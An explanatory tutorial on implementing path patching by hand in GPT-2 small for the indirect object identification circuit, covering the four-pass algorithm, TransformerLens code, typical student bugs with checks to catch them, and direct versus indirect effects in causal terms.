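# Implementing Path Patching by Hand in GPT-2 Small, and the Errors Students Make

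## The task, the model and the classroom exercise

Path patching is an experiment that measures how much one component of a neural network affects another along a chosen route, with the other routes blocked. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a trained model produce a given behavior. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and used it to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

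GPT-2 small is useful for teaching partly because it is tiny by current standards. It runs on a free cloud GPU, and students can compare their results with published ones. Rebuilding the analysis by hand has become a standard course exercise. Mistakes are hard to notice because an incorrect path patching program usually runs without an error message and produces a 12-by-12 grid of numbers, a few of them large, much as a correct program would.

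### Inside GPT-2 small

The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it predicts the next token by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers between the input and the logits. At every position the model carries a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its place in the text. Each layer adds the outputs of its 12 attention heads to the stream, then the output of its MLP, a small network with one hidden layer. Because components only add to the stream, its final value at a position is, apart from some constant terms, the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Path patching depends on this additive structure, which lets an experimenter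 replace one head's term in the sum that a later component takes as input.

Heads are usually named by layer and then number, both counted from 0, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer. They are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position, each a vector of 64 numbers. At the last token, for example, it takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position up to and including that one, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies a softmax. The resulting weights add up to 1 and are called the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds that output to the residual stream at the last token.

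A head's queries and keys determine where it moves information from, and its values determine what information it moves. The query comes from the position that receives the information, while the keys and values come from the positions the head attends to. A student who patches a head's query at the token "Mary" therefore does not change that head's output at the end of the sentence.

An MLP processes each position separately and moves no information between them. It runs after the attention heads in its layer, so head 9.9 can influence the layer 9 MLP but no other head in layer 9.

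One more operation stands in front of every component that reads the residual stream, including the final step that produces the logits. This is LayerNorm. For a vector *x* with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, taken over its 768 entries, it computes

(*x* − *m*) / *s*

and then applies a fixed, learned rescaling and shift. The divisor *s* is the LayerNorm scale. It depends on the whole vector, which spoils the neat additivity a little. If replacing one head's output makes *s* 5% larger, the next component receives every other contribution about 5% smaller, although the experimenter touched none of them.

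### The task and its two kinds of prompt

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a sentence mentions two people, then repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should name the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled in from a list of 100 English first names and a list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. The repeated name comes first in some sentences ("John and Mary ... John") and second in others ("Mary and John ... John").

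Four token positions have their own names, and a fifth, the token just after the subject's first mention, matters for one part of the circuit. Here are all five in the example sentence, next to a counterfactual prompt of the kind explained later.

| Position | Meaning | Index | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | indirect object, the correct answer | 1 | Mary | Alice |
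| S1 | subject, first mention | 3 | John | Paul |
| S1+1 | the token after S1 | 4 | went | went |
| S2 | subject, second mention | 9 | John | Steven |
| END | last token, where the model predicts | 13 | to | to |

Indices start at 0 with "When". Some software puts a start marker before the sentence, which raises every index by one.

The score for the task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name, both read at END. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name over the repeated one. The score doesn't measure how either name compares with the other words in the vocabulary, and the correct name gets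 an average probability of only 49%. The subtraction is useful because it cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally.

Path patching pairs each original prompt with a counterfactual prompt, from which the experimenter takes replacement activations (an activation is any number or vector that the model computes along the way). Wang and colleagues kept the template and put in three unrelated random names, as in "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Steven gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical and a name should still come next, but no name is repeated, so there is no correct answer. Neither "Mary" nor "John" has an advantage on such prompts, so their logit difference averages zero. The scale for any patch therefore runs from 3.56 (no damage) down to 0 (the task information is gone), though some patches land outside it. The wording of the two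 prompts is deliberately kept almost identical. *How to think about activation patching* points out that a single sentence activates many circuits besides the one being studied, and that most of them behave the same whichever name is the indirect object. Patching between two such similar prompts leaves these circuits out of the measurement.

Teaching material often uses a different partner prompt. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* changes only the repeated name, so that "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to" and the right answer flips to "John". *Finding circuits in language models* by arena-in-12-weeks, a third-party study guide to a well-known interpretability curriculum, does the same. With this pair, the score runs from positive to negative, so the gap is roughly twice as wide. The two prompts are identical up to S2, and no position in GPT-2 small can attend to later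 ones, so every activation before S2 is identical too. Patching any head at IO, S1 or S1+1 will therefore have exactly zero effect, however important the head is. A student who reuses this pair from an introductory exercise to replicate the full circuit will miss the part at those positions.

### The circuit in outline

Wang and colleagues found a circuit (a subset of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task) of 26 heads in seven classes. At S2, duplicate token heads such as 0.1 and 3.0 attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, including 5.5 and 6.9, also detect the repetition, but they attend from S2 to S1+1, where previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have recorded which token came just before. At END, the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) read this signal from S2 and write it into the residual stream, where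 it changes the queries of the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). The name movers copy the name they attend to into the output. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mostly to IO and avoid the repeated name, so the model outputs "Mary". Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, make "Mary" less likely, and a set of backup name movers takes over when an experimenter disables the main ones.

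### Node patching and the question it leaves open

Most students first meet a simpler experiment, node patching, more often called activation patching. To patch head 8.6 at END, the experimenter runs the counterfactual prompt and caches its activations, then runs the original prompt with a hook, a function that overwrites the head's output at END with the cached one during the run. The model then recomputes everything that follows. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to, say, 3.0, the head's output accounted for 0.56 of it.

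The opposite direction is just as common. There the experimenter copies an activation from the original run into the counterfactual run and looks for recovery:

recovery = (patched score − counterfactual score) / (original score − counterfactual score)

A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the full score. Values can fall below 0 if a patch hurts, or rise above 1 if it overcorrects. Patching the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time gives a heatmap that arena-in-12-weeks describes as the usual one. It is bright at S2 in the early layers, then at END from around layer 7. Information about the repeated name moves from S2 to END at about that depth.

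Node patching measures a head's total effect without separating the ways the head could produce it. Head 8.6, for example, could write "Mary" directly into the output, change where head 9.9 attends, or feed an MLP that does something else entirely. Projecting the residual stream at END onto the direction that separates the two names, layer by layer, narrows this down somewhat by showing how much of the answer is already there. According to the same guide, this score stays near zero until layer 7, and almost all of it comes from the attention heads of layer 9. A head in layer 7 or 8 can therefore have a large effect under node patching while writing very little of the answer itself. Such a head must act through a later component, but neither measurement identifies that component or shows whether the signal enters through its query, key or value.

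David Bau, who leads an interpretability group at Northeastern University, illustrates this with a story in a class transcript published by Bau Lab. A time traveler prevents World War II by moving a cup of coffee from one side of a café table to the other. The experiment proves that the cup matters, but the traveler still has no idea why. To find out, the traveler would have to move the cup again and undo all the consequences except one, such as a certain customer falling asleep that afternoon.

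In path patching, the experimenter chooses a sender, the head whose output gets replaced, and a receiver, the input whose response they want to study (a query, key or value of some later head, or the final residual stream). In Wang and colleagues' version, the other attention heads stay frozen at their values from the original prompt while the change travels from sender to receiver. The MLPs in between recompute, so the path includes routes through them. A stricter variant, edge patching, also freezes the MLPs, leaving only the direct residual connection. People use both names loosely, and the two experiments can give different numbers for the same pair of heads.

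### How students meet it

The best-known version of the exercise comes from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a training programme for people who want to do technical AI safety work. According to ARENA, it put the material online because far more people applied to its in-person courses than it could take. The interpretability chapter has 12 exercise sets, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, and set 1.4.1 is Indirect Object Identification. This set introduces the model and the task, then covers logit attribution (the projection described above), node patching, path patching and finally a full replication of the circuit.

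Callum McDougall, who built the exercise set, started from a notebook by Neel Nanda in the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library that supplies caches and hooks for models like GPT-2. The rest came from replicating the paper directly. Most of the coding consisted of writing variants of path patching and then combining them into a single function. There were many variants, some of them complicated, so McDougall introduced the idea with the simplest, a patch from one component to the final residual stream. Students get to queries, keys and values afterwards. McDougall also tended to turn problems from the replication into hints for the exercises.

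Some students who start the material don't reach the path patching section. The arena-in-12-weeks schedule has students stop before it and lists it as optional, and an earlier version of the guide labels it "stretch". So many people may know path patching only from a diagram and a paragraph.

University courses also teach path patching. Northeastern University (2026) ran a graduate class on the inner workings of neural networks in spring 2026, open to students with a background in linear algebra, probability, deep learning and PyTorch. The 10 March session covered circuits. The lecturer introduced path patching as a way to find the important connections in a network, starting at the logits and working backward, and warned students that the steps were confusing.

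The questions in the Bau Lab transcript support this. One student asked what counts as an edge. Another asked whether the MLPs recompute after the patch. The lecturer had first suggested imagining them fixed, but in the paper they do recompute. The lecturer added that one could also keep them fixed, which amounts to switching from path patching to edge patching. A third student asked why heads downstream of the sender stayed the same when the program runs the model forward again. They would change if the program didn't overwrite them. Someone else asked why the direct effect matters if a head may act only through another head. The lecturer replied that the search goes backward one step at a time, so such a head will turn up at the next step, once the other head has become the receiver. The lecturer was also unsure at first why one of the red arrows in the paper's diagram was red, and worked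 out the reason in front of the class.

### What anyone knows about the errors

Nobody appears to have published a survey of student submissions or an error rate for this exercise. The closest record is McDougall's hints, which reflect where one experienced programmer got stuck. A reviewer of *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small*, a retrospective by the paper's authors, concluded from it that causal interventions are powerful but hard to do appropriately. That general lesson doesn't identify which lines of code students get wrong.

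An account of typical errors therefore has to rest on written warnings and on working out what a given faulty program computes. The second kind of evidence is fairly firm, because the model's architecture determines what a program with one step missing measures, but it doesn't show how many students write that program.

A code comment in arena-in-12-weeks warns against picking out the column of logits for "Mary" across the whole batch. Each prompt has its own correct and incorrect name, so the program must look up the matching pair of logits for each row. Suppose a student instead scores all eight of the guide's sentences as the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit. Two sentences contain those names, with opposite answers, so their scores roughly cancel. The other six contain neither name and contribute little. The average is near zero, and the student concludes that GPT-2 small cannot do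 the task. Printing the score for each sentence reveals the mistake.

Course notes can also mislead students. Northeastern University's *Week 8*, the written tutorial for the March class, correctly describes the goal as replacing the contribution of component A to the input of component B, but its implementation steps never mention freezing the heads in between. They have the student run the corrupted prompt up to B, replace A's output with the clean one, let B read the modified residual stream and continue normally. In the tutorial's example, A is head 3.2 and B is head 7.5. If the student's hook overwrites the output of 3.2 while layer 3 is running, every later component is affected. The program never uses 7.5, so this is node patching. If the student waits until layer 7 and edits the residual stream there, layers 4 to 6 keep their old values, but the other eleven heads of layer 7 and every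 later component also read the edit.

Comparing a run that uses 7.5 as the receiver with one that uses 7.6 catches both versions. If the two results agree to the last digit, the receiver is having no effect.

The same tutorial states that earlier heads influence the name movers through their keys, but Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the queries. A student who relies on the tutorial to choose the receiver can write correct code that patches the wrong input. The tutorial lists common pitfalls, including mistaking correlation for causation, testing on too narrow a dataset and overlooking redundant heads. These all concern how to interpret a result, and none would help a student find where their code fails to freeze an activation.

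## From one head to the output: the simplest experiment

Path patching takes four runs of the model, and Wang and colleagues give the steps as a short algorithm in an appendix. The easiest receiver to start with is the final residual stream, the vector from which the model computes its logits. With that receiver, the experiment measures how much each head contributes to the choice between "Mary" and "John", excluding any effect that passes through later heads.

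### The four passes

The algorithm needs an original prompt, its counterfactual, a sender and a receiver.

1. Pass A runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the output of every head.
2. Pass B does the same with the original prompt.
3. Pass C runs the original prompt again, with hooks on all 144 heads. The sender's output gets its value from pass A, and every other head's output gets its value from pass B. The MLPs and LayerNorms compute normally from whatever reaches them. The program records the receiver.
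4. Pass D runs the original prompt one last time, with nothing frozen. A hook replaces the receiver with its value from pass C, and everything after the receiver recomputes.

The sender's score is the logit difference in pass D minus the logit difference in pass B. A negative score means the head was helping the model choose the correct name. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

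Freezing removes every route that runs from the sender through another head to the receiver. Only heads in layers after the sender's need freezing. Heads in the same or earlier layers never read the sender's output, so they would keep their original values anyway. Freezing them too does no harm and lets one rule cover all the layers.

### Why pass D needs no run of its own here

Call the final residual stream at END *r* in pass B. It is a sum of component outputs, and if the sender is in layer *L*, pass C turns it into

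*r*′ = *r* + (sender's output in A − sender's output in B) + (changes in the outputs of MLPs *L* to 11)

No other term changes, because the hooks hold the other heads fixed. Pass D takes the original prompt through all 12 layers, discards the *r* it arrives at, and puts *r*′ in its place. The only steps left are the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits:

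logits in D = unembed(LayerNorm(*r*′))

But if pass C runs to the end, it performs these same two steps on the same vector, so it already produces pass D's logits. A sweep over all the senders therefore takes 2 + 144 = 146 runs instead of 2 + 288 = 290.

Pass D is still worth writing once, because later experiments with a query, key or value as the receiver require it. For any one sender, the long and short versions must give the same logits.

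Wang and colleagues patched each sender at END only. A student who patches the sender at every position gets the same scores. The hooks hold every other head fixed and MLPs move nothing between positions, so a change in the sender's output at "John" can't reach END.

### The sweep in code

Tutorials for this exercise and current software don't always use the same names. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new way of loading models into the library and a uniform scheme for naming hook points, the places in a model where a hook can attach. The old names still work as aliases. These are the ones that matter here, with *L* for the layer:

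| Activation | Current name | Older name |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | `blocks.L.attn.o.hook_in` | `blocks.L.attn.hook_z` |
| Residual stream after layer *L* | `blocks.L.hook_out` | `blocks.L.hook_resid_post` |

Because the output matrix is fixed, replacing a head's 64 numbers at the first hook point has the same effect as replacing its term in the residual stream. The receiver is the second hook point with *L* = 11, and the hook goes there in the long version of pass D.

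The sweep looks roughly like this. The function `logit_diff` returns the average logit difference over the batch.

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

names = [f"blocks.{L}.attn.o.hook_in" for L in range(12)]
_, new = model.run_with_cache(new_tokens, names_filter=names)          # pass A
logits, orig = model.run_with_cache(orig_tokens, names_filter=names)   # pass B
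baseline = logit_diff(logits)

def edit(z, hook, name, sender):
    layer, head = sender
    z = orig[name].clone()                       # freeze all 12 heads of a layer
    if name == names[layer]:
        z[:, :, head] = new[name][:, :, head]    # then patch the sender
    return z

for sender in all_144_heads:                     # pass C, once per sender
    hooks = [(name, partial(edit, name=name, sender=sender)) for name in names]
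    logits = model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=hooks)
    score[sender] = logit_diff(logits) - baseline
```

Students can easily lose two details when they rewrite this program. The `.clone()` makes a copy so that the program doesn't edit its own cache. The `partial` fixes the layer name when the program creates each hook. If the function took the name from the surrounding loop instead, Python would look it up only when the hook ran, after the loop had finished, and every layer would receive the head outputs of layer 11.

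The third detail is the shape of the tensor. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists batch, position and 768 as the common shape for this group of hook points. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, the library splits the last dimension at this point into 12 heads of 64. The program above relies on that split. Without it, `z[:, :, 9]` would still be valid, but it would select one of the 768 numbers instead of a head, and the resulting map would be almost blank. Printing the shape of one cached tensor is a quick way to check that it ends in 12 and 64.

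`enable_compatibility_mode` rewrites the weights into a form that many older tutorials assume. This doesn't change the path patching scores, up to rounding, but the program must call it before filling the caches. One of the changes moves the value bias out of the head outputs and into a later term. Head outputs cached before the call still contain the bias, so freezing heads to those outputs adds it a second time, in every layer and for every sender. This shifts every score in the map, including the scores of heads that do nothing.

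### The map to expect

Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads in the last layers have a large effect on the logit difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowers it a lot, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raises it. Most other heads have an effect close to zero, including those in layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are.

The signs fit the roles of these heads. Patching a name mover replaces output that made "Mary" more likely with output from a sentence about Alice, Paul and Steven. Patching a negative name mover removes output that made "Mary" less likely.

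Path patching shows that the heads' outputs matter, but not that the heads copy names, so Wang and colleagues tested copying separately. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. Then they converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the name's logit was among the five highest in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two negative heads, they first reversed the sign of the matrices and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. A student whose map looks odd can use this calculation as a check, because it needs no counterfactual prompt, freezing or sweep.

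A student's numbers needn't match the published ones exactly, because the sentences are random and sample sizes differ. For example, *attribution_path_patch.py*, a setup script that uses the ARENA exercise files, creates 25 pairs of prompts. If the pairs are independent, the random error with 25 is almost three times as large as with 200. The script also leaves out the start marker, which TransformerLens adds by default. Differences like these can change the size of an effect somewhat, but they shouldn't make head 9.9's effect positive or produce large effects in layer 3.

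### When nothing holds the later heads fixed

Suppose the student patches the sender and forgets to freeze. The program then performs node patching and measures total effects.

The map still contains the heads the student is looking for. According to *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, a course page that accompanies the ARENA exercise, node patching also picks out 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 on one side and 10.7 and 11.10 on the other. A student who checks for those five heads will wrongly conclude that the program works.

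In the other rows, heads in layers 7 and 8 now have large scores, although they write little of the answer themselves. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads at once and let everything after them recompute. When the replacements came from sentences with the two people's roles swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. A student who believes they have measured direct effects would mistake these heads for name movers. If the program patches the sender at every position, some early heads that act at S2 also show up.

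The bottom row is correct even without freezing, because there are no attention heads after layer 11 to freeze. The total effect of 11.10 therefore equals its score in the proper experiment, which makes it a poor head to test the program on.

A program that does contain a freezing loop can still produce the same map because of an off-by-one mistake. If the loop covers layers 0 up to the sender's layer, it freezes only heads that wouldn't have changed and skips the later layers, which contain all the heads that needed freezing.

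A quick test for both versions is to patch an early head, such as 3.0, at S2 only. With correct freezing, the score is exactly zero because every route from S2 to END passes through another head. Any other value means that some later head is still recomputing.

### When one hook undoes another

Some students write two hooks, one that patches the sender and one that freezes a whole layer. In the sender's own layer, both attach to the same point. Hooks run in the order the program registers them, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. If the patch comes first, the freeze overwrites all 12 heads, including the sender, with their original values. The model therefore runs the original prompt with its original activations, so all 144 scores are zero.

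A heatmap of scores that are all effectively zero may not look blank, because many plotting functions stretch the color scale to fit the data. Rounding differences of a millionth of a logit can show up in full red and blue. The student can catch this by checking the color bar or printing the largest score.

To fix it, the program can register the freeze first or do both jobs in one function, as the code above does. TransformerLens also has a `prepend=True` option that puts a hook at the front of the queue.

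A user in the PyTorch forum thread *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?* had a similar problem. One set of hooks switched heads off and another recorded what the layer produced, but the recordings didn't reflect the change. The user concluded that `prepend=True` solved the ordering problem, but the recorded attention weights still stayed the same. The user had assumed that overwriting a head's output would change them. The layer computes its attention weights before its output, so the edit can't affect the weights in that layer, whatever order the hooks run in.

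### Hooks from an earlier run

PyTorch attaches hooks to the model itself, and they stay there until something removes them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* warns that if a student debugs a broken hook and adds a corrected one, "the broken one is still there". By default, `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the run, but a hook that the student attaches directly with `add_hook` remains.

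The damage depends on what the old hook does. Suppose the student knocked out the three name movers in an earlier exercise, replacing their outputs with averages over other sentences, and never removed the hooks. Passes A and B then store the same averages for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Swapping one for the other changes nothing, so the three most important heads in the map score exactly zero.

The problem is hard to spot from the baseline. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. The student sees a model that does the task about as well as it should and a map in which other heads have replaced the usual ones, and could easily write this up as a failure to replicate the paper.

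Exact zeros in a few cells of an otherwise ordinary map are a good clue, because two different sentences almost never give a head identical outputs at END.

A different pattern appears when the sweep itself leaves hooks behind. Suppose the program freezes each head separately and, for each new sender, adds a hook that edits only that head. If it never removes these hooks and they run after the freeze, the tenth run patches ten heads, and the last run patches all 144. With the combined function above, old copies happen to do no damage, because the newest hook runs last and overwrites the whole layer. Calling `reset_hooks` before the sweep removes temporary hooks, and `reset_hooks(including_permanent=True)` also removes permanent ones.

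### Swapped caches

"Most bugs are swapped variables", the author of *The IOI circuit & activation patching* writes, and recommends strict names such as `clean_tokens` and `corrupted_cache`. The advice is sound, but the words "clean" and "corrupted" carry a trap of their own here. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) lists the library's built-in patching functions, which run the corrupted prompt and copy activations into it from the clean one. Wang and colleagues go the other way. To use a built-in function in their direction, a student would have to pass the original prompt as `corrupted_tokens` and the counterfactual activations as `clean_cache`. (These functions do node patching in any case.)

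The reverse experiment swaps `orig` and `new` in the sweep, so every head has its counterfactual value except the sender, which has its original one. The logit difference starts at about 0 instead of 3.56, and the experiment measures how much of the original difference one head can restore. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 lower it.

The student's map depends on the baseline. If the program subtracts the counterfactual run's score, the map looks like the correct one with its colors reversed. If it still subtracts 3.56, nearly every cell is around −3.56, and the name movers stand out as the least negative.

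Reversing the colors by hand would give only approximately the right answer. The sender's change is the same vector with the opposite sign, so the scores would be exact opposites if the rest of the model were linear. But the MLPs and the LayerNorm scale are not linear, and each experiment starts from different activations. The conclusions also differ, because removing a head's contribution from a working run tests whether the head was necessary there, while adding it to a run without the answer tests how much the head can do alone.

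Passing the wrong tokens to the model in pass C makes no difference if the caches are in the right places. Both prompts have "to" at END, in the same position, so the residual stream there starts from the same vector. Information from other tokens can reach END only through heads, and the hooks set every head's output from the caches. The same mistake matters in later experiments at S2, where one prompt has "John" and the other "Steven", so a correct map here doesn't prove that the tokens are right.

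### A cache that changes during the sweep

The last of these bugs can come from copying the published algorithm too faithfully. For pass C, Wang and colleagues first set the patched activations equal to the original ones, then replace the sender's entry with its counterfactual value. On paper, the first step makes a copy. In Python it doesn't:

```python
patched = orig                                         # a second name for the same cache
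patched[name][:, :, head] = new[name][:, :, head]      # this edits orig too
```

The first sender's score is correct. When the program moves on to the second sender, it freezes the first one at its counterfactual value, because `orig` now contains that value. Each later score therefore includes the effects of all the earlier senders.

Suppose the true scores of heads 9.6, 9.7, 9.8 and 9.9 are −0.5, 0, 0 and −1 (invented numbers), and the effects add. The faulty program reports −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. In the full map, the early rows look normal because the early heads have little direct effect, but from 9.6 on, almost every cell is strongly negative. It looks as if the last three layers are full of name movers, which is plausible enough for a student to believe.

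The student can predict the value of the final cell, which belongs to head 11.11. By then, all 144 heads have their counterfactual outputs, and the residual stream at END started from the same vector in both prompts. The model therefore produces the counterfactual run's logits at END, where the logit difference averages zero. As a result, 11.11 scores about −3.56, although it has no known role in the task. The running total can fall even lower before the final cell, since 10.7 and 11.10 keep lowering the logit for "Mary" until they are patched.

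Replacing the first line with `patched = dict(orig)` doesn't help, because the new dictionary still holds the same tensors, each of which contains all 12 heads of a layer. The program has to copy the tensor before writing to it.

A two-hook program can hit the same bug once the student has fixed the order of the hooks. The freeze hook returns the cached tensor itself, and the patch hook, which now runs second, writes the sender's new value into that tensor in place. TransformerLens describes this pattern as common, and it's harmless when the tensor belongs to the current run. Here it changes the cache, so each patch carries over into later runs. A student who has just fixed an all-zero map may then get a cumulative one, which will look like progress.

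### Checks for the sweep

If the freeze erases the patch, every experiment gives a score of zero, so the code still passes tests where zero is correct, such as patching between identical prompts. The student therefore needs some checks whose correct answer is zero and some whose correct answer is a known nonzero number.

| Check | Correct result | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the original prompts as their own counterfactuals | Every score is 0 | A patch that takes its values from the wrong head, layer or sentence |
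| Freeze all 144 heads and patch none | The original logits | Swapped caches, a cache from before the weights changed, hooks that all use the last layer's name |
| Patch all 144 heads | The counterfactual logits at END | A freeze that erases the patch |
| Patch 3.0 at S2 only | A score of 0 | Missing or incomplete freezing |
| Run the senders in random order | The same map | An overwritten cache, hooks that pile up |
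| Compare the original cache with a copy from before the sweep | No difference | An overwritten cache |
| Compare pass B with a freshly loaded model | The same logits | Hooks from earlier work |

The check with identical prompts is probably the most natural one to write, but it catches none of the five bugs above in their usual form. Without freezing, the result is still zero. Swapping the caches has no effect because they are identical, and overwriting a cache leaves its values unchanged. The check is good at finding indexing mistakes, which the other checks may miss.

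The second check should run both before and after the sweep. If the cache has changed in between, the later run will produce the counterfactual logits instead of the original ones.

"Zero" and "the same" here mean within rounding error. On the same machine with the same batch size, the numbers often agree to the last digit. A different batch size can change the order in which the model adds numbers and shift a logit by roughly 0.00001, but a discrepancy of 0.01 needs another explanation.

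To check whether the sweep has overwritten the cache, the student needs to copy it beforehand by calling `.clone()` on each tensor. With `before = orig`, both names refer to the same cache, so the comparison finds no difference even if the sweep has changed it.

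## Direct and mediated effects: three interventions on one small model

The sweep froze every attention head except the sender and let the MLPs recompute. A student could also freeze the MLPs too, or freeze nothing, and report any of the three results as the effect of a head on the output. A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much these results can differ.

### Three numbers for one head

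The model has a sender, one later head and one MLP. Each writes a single number.

- The sender writes *a*, which is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.
- The later head reads the sender and writes *b* = −0.5*a*.
- The MLP reads both heads and writes *m* = 0.25(*a* + *b*).
- The output, which stands in for the logit difference, is *a* + *b* + *m*.

On the original prompt, *b* is −1, *m* is 0.25 and the output is 1.25. On the counterfactual prompt, every value is 0. Each intervention below runs the model on the original prompt with *a* set to 0.

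| Intervention | Later head, *b* | MLP, *m* | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node patching | recomputes: −0.5 × 0 = 0 | recomputes: 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −1.25 |
| Path patching | frozen at −1 | recomputes: 0.25 × (0 − 1) = −0.25 | 0 − 1 − 0.25 = −1.25 | −2.5 |
| Edge patching | frozen at −1 | frozen at 0.25 | 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75 | −2 |

A few lines of Python reproduce the table. Passing a value for `b` or `m` freezes that component.

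```python
def output(a, b=None, m=None):
    if b is None: b = -0.5 * a
    if m is None: m = 0.25 * (a + b)
    return a + b + m

output(0) - output(2)                  # node patching: -1.25
output(0, b=-1) - output(2)            # path patching: -2.5
output(0, b=-1, m=0.25) - output(2)    # edge patching: -2.0
```

A student who has only the −1.25 would draw one arrow from the sender to the output and leave out the later head, which cancels half of what the sender contributes. With −2.5, the arrow is twice as strong, and the mismatch with the total gives the student a reason to look for a head that works against the sender. But a reader could take a plain arrow to mean that all 2.5 goes straight to the output, when 0.5 of it goes through the MLP. With −2, the arrow represents only the residual connection, and the student has to draw the route through the MLP separately.

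These numbers are all correct, but they come from different interventions. A student who gets −2 with one intervention when a paper reports −2.5 with another may spend an evening looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

### "Direct" needs a list of intermediate components

The vocabulary comes from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives definitions that also work for nonlinear systems. Applied to patching, these definitions start with a change in the sender's output and a set *Z* of intermediate components that the experimenter chooses.

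- The total effect is the change in the output when the sender changes and everything after it responds.
- The natural direct effect is the change when the sender changes but *Z* keeps the values it had before.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the sender stays as it was but *Z* takes the values it would have had after the sender's change.

Let *Z* contain only the later head. The total effect is −1.25 and the direct effect is −2.5. For the indirect effect, *a* stays at 2 and *b* goes to 0, so *m* becomes 0.5 and the output rises from 1.25 to 2.5, an effect of +1.25.

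Freezing the other heads at their original values gives a natural direct effect. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which holds *Z* at a value the experimenter chooses. A program that freezes the other heads at zero or at an average measures the controlled effect. The two effects are equal in the small model because it is linear, but they can differ in GPT-2.

Nothing in these definitions determines what belongs in *Z*, and each choice gives its own direct effect:

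| Components in *Z* | Direct effect of the sender |
|---|---|
| none | −1.25 (the total effect) |
| the MLP | −1 |
| the later head and the MLP | −2 |
| the later head | −2.5 |

The sender's direct effect is therefore undefined until someone lists the intermediate components in *Z*. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes the general point that *Z* need not contain every intermediate variable. A direct effect relative to *Z* can still pass through a variable outside it. Wang and colleagues put the other attention heads in *Z* and leave the MLPs out.

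The term "indirect" has a similar problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes node patching as a way to estimate a natural indirect effect, while this section describes it as measuring a total effect. Both descriptions are correct because they start from different causes. The paper treats the prompt as the cause and the patched head as the intermediate step, while a student who asks what a head does treats the head's output as the cause.

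In the small model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total: −2.5 + 1.25 = −1.25. In general this holds only for linear systems, so subtracting the direct effect from the total is not a reliable way to get the indirect effect. One of Pearl's examples is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing. Treatment then cures the patient, so the total effect is a full recovery. The direct effect is zero because treatment fails without aspirin, and the indirect effect is zero because aspirin fails without treatment. Effects can combine this way in GPT-2 because attention multiplies weights by values.

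Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how far GPT-2 small is from additive on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Putting head 9.9's counterfactual output into the original run lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while putting its original output into the counterfactual run raised it by 2.58. A linear model wouldn't have this gap. They call it an interaction, meaning that the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Head 9.9 ranks twelfth among all heads by the first measurement and first by the second, so a student who used node patching in the original paper's direction, from counterfactual to original, could overlook one of the main name movers.

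### Giving every route its own copy of the input

Freezing blocks components, so it cannot isolate every route. One example is the route from the sender through the later head and then the MLP to the output. To measure this route alone, we have to change *b* in the MLP's input but keep it the same where it enters the output directly. A hook that overwrites *b* gives both places the same value.

Pearl's path-specific effect solves this because we choose connections instead of components. Each component reads the changed values along the chosen connections and the original values along all others. Here the MLP reads the original *a* and the changed *b*, so it writes 0.25 × (2 + 0) = 0.5. The output adds this to the original *a* and *b*, which gives 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Removing the route from *b* through the MLP therefore raises the output by 0.25.

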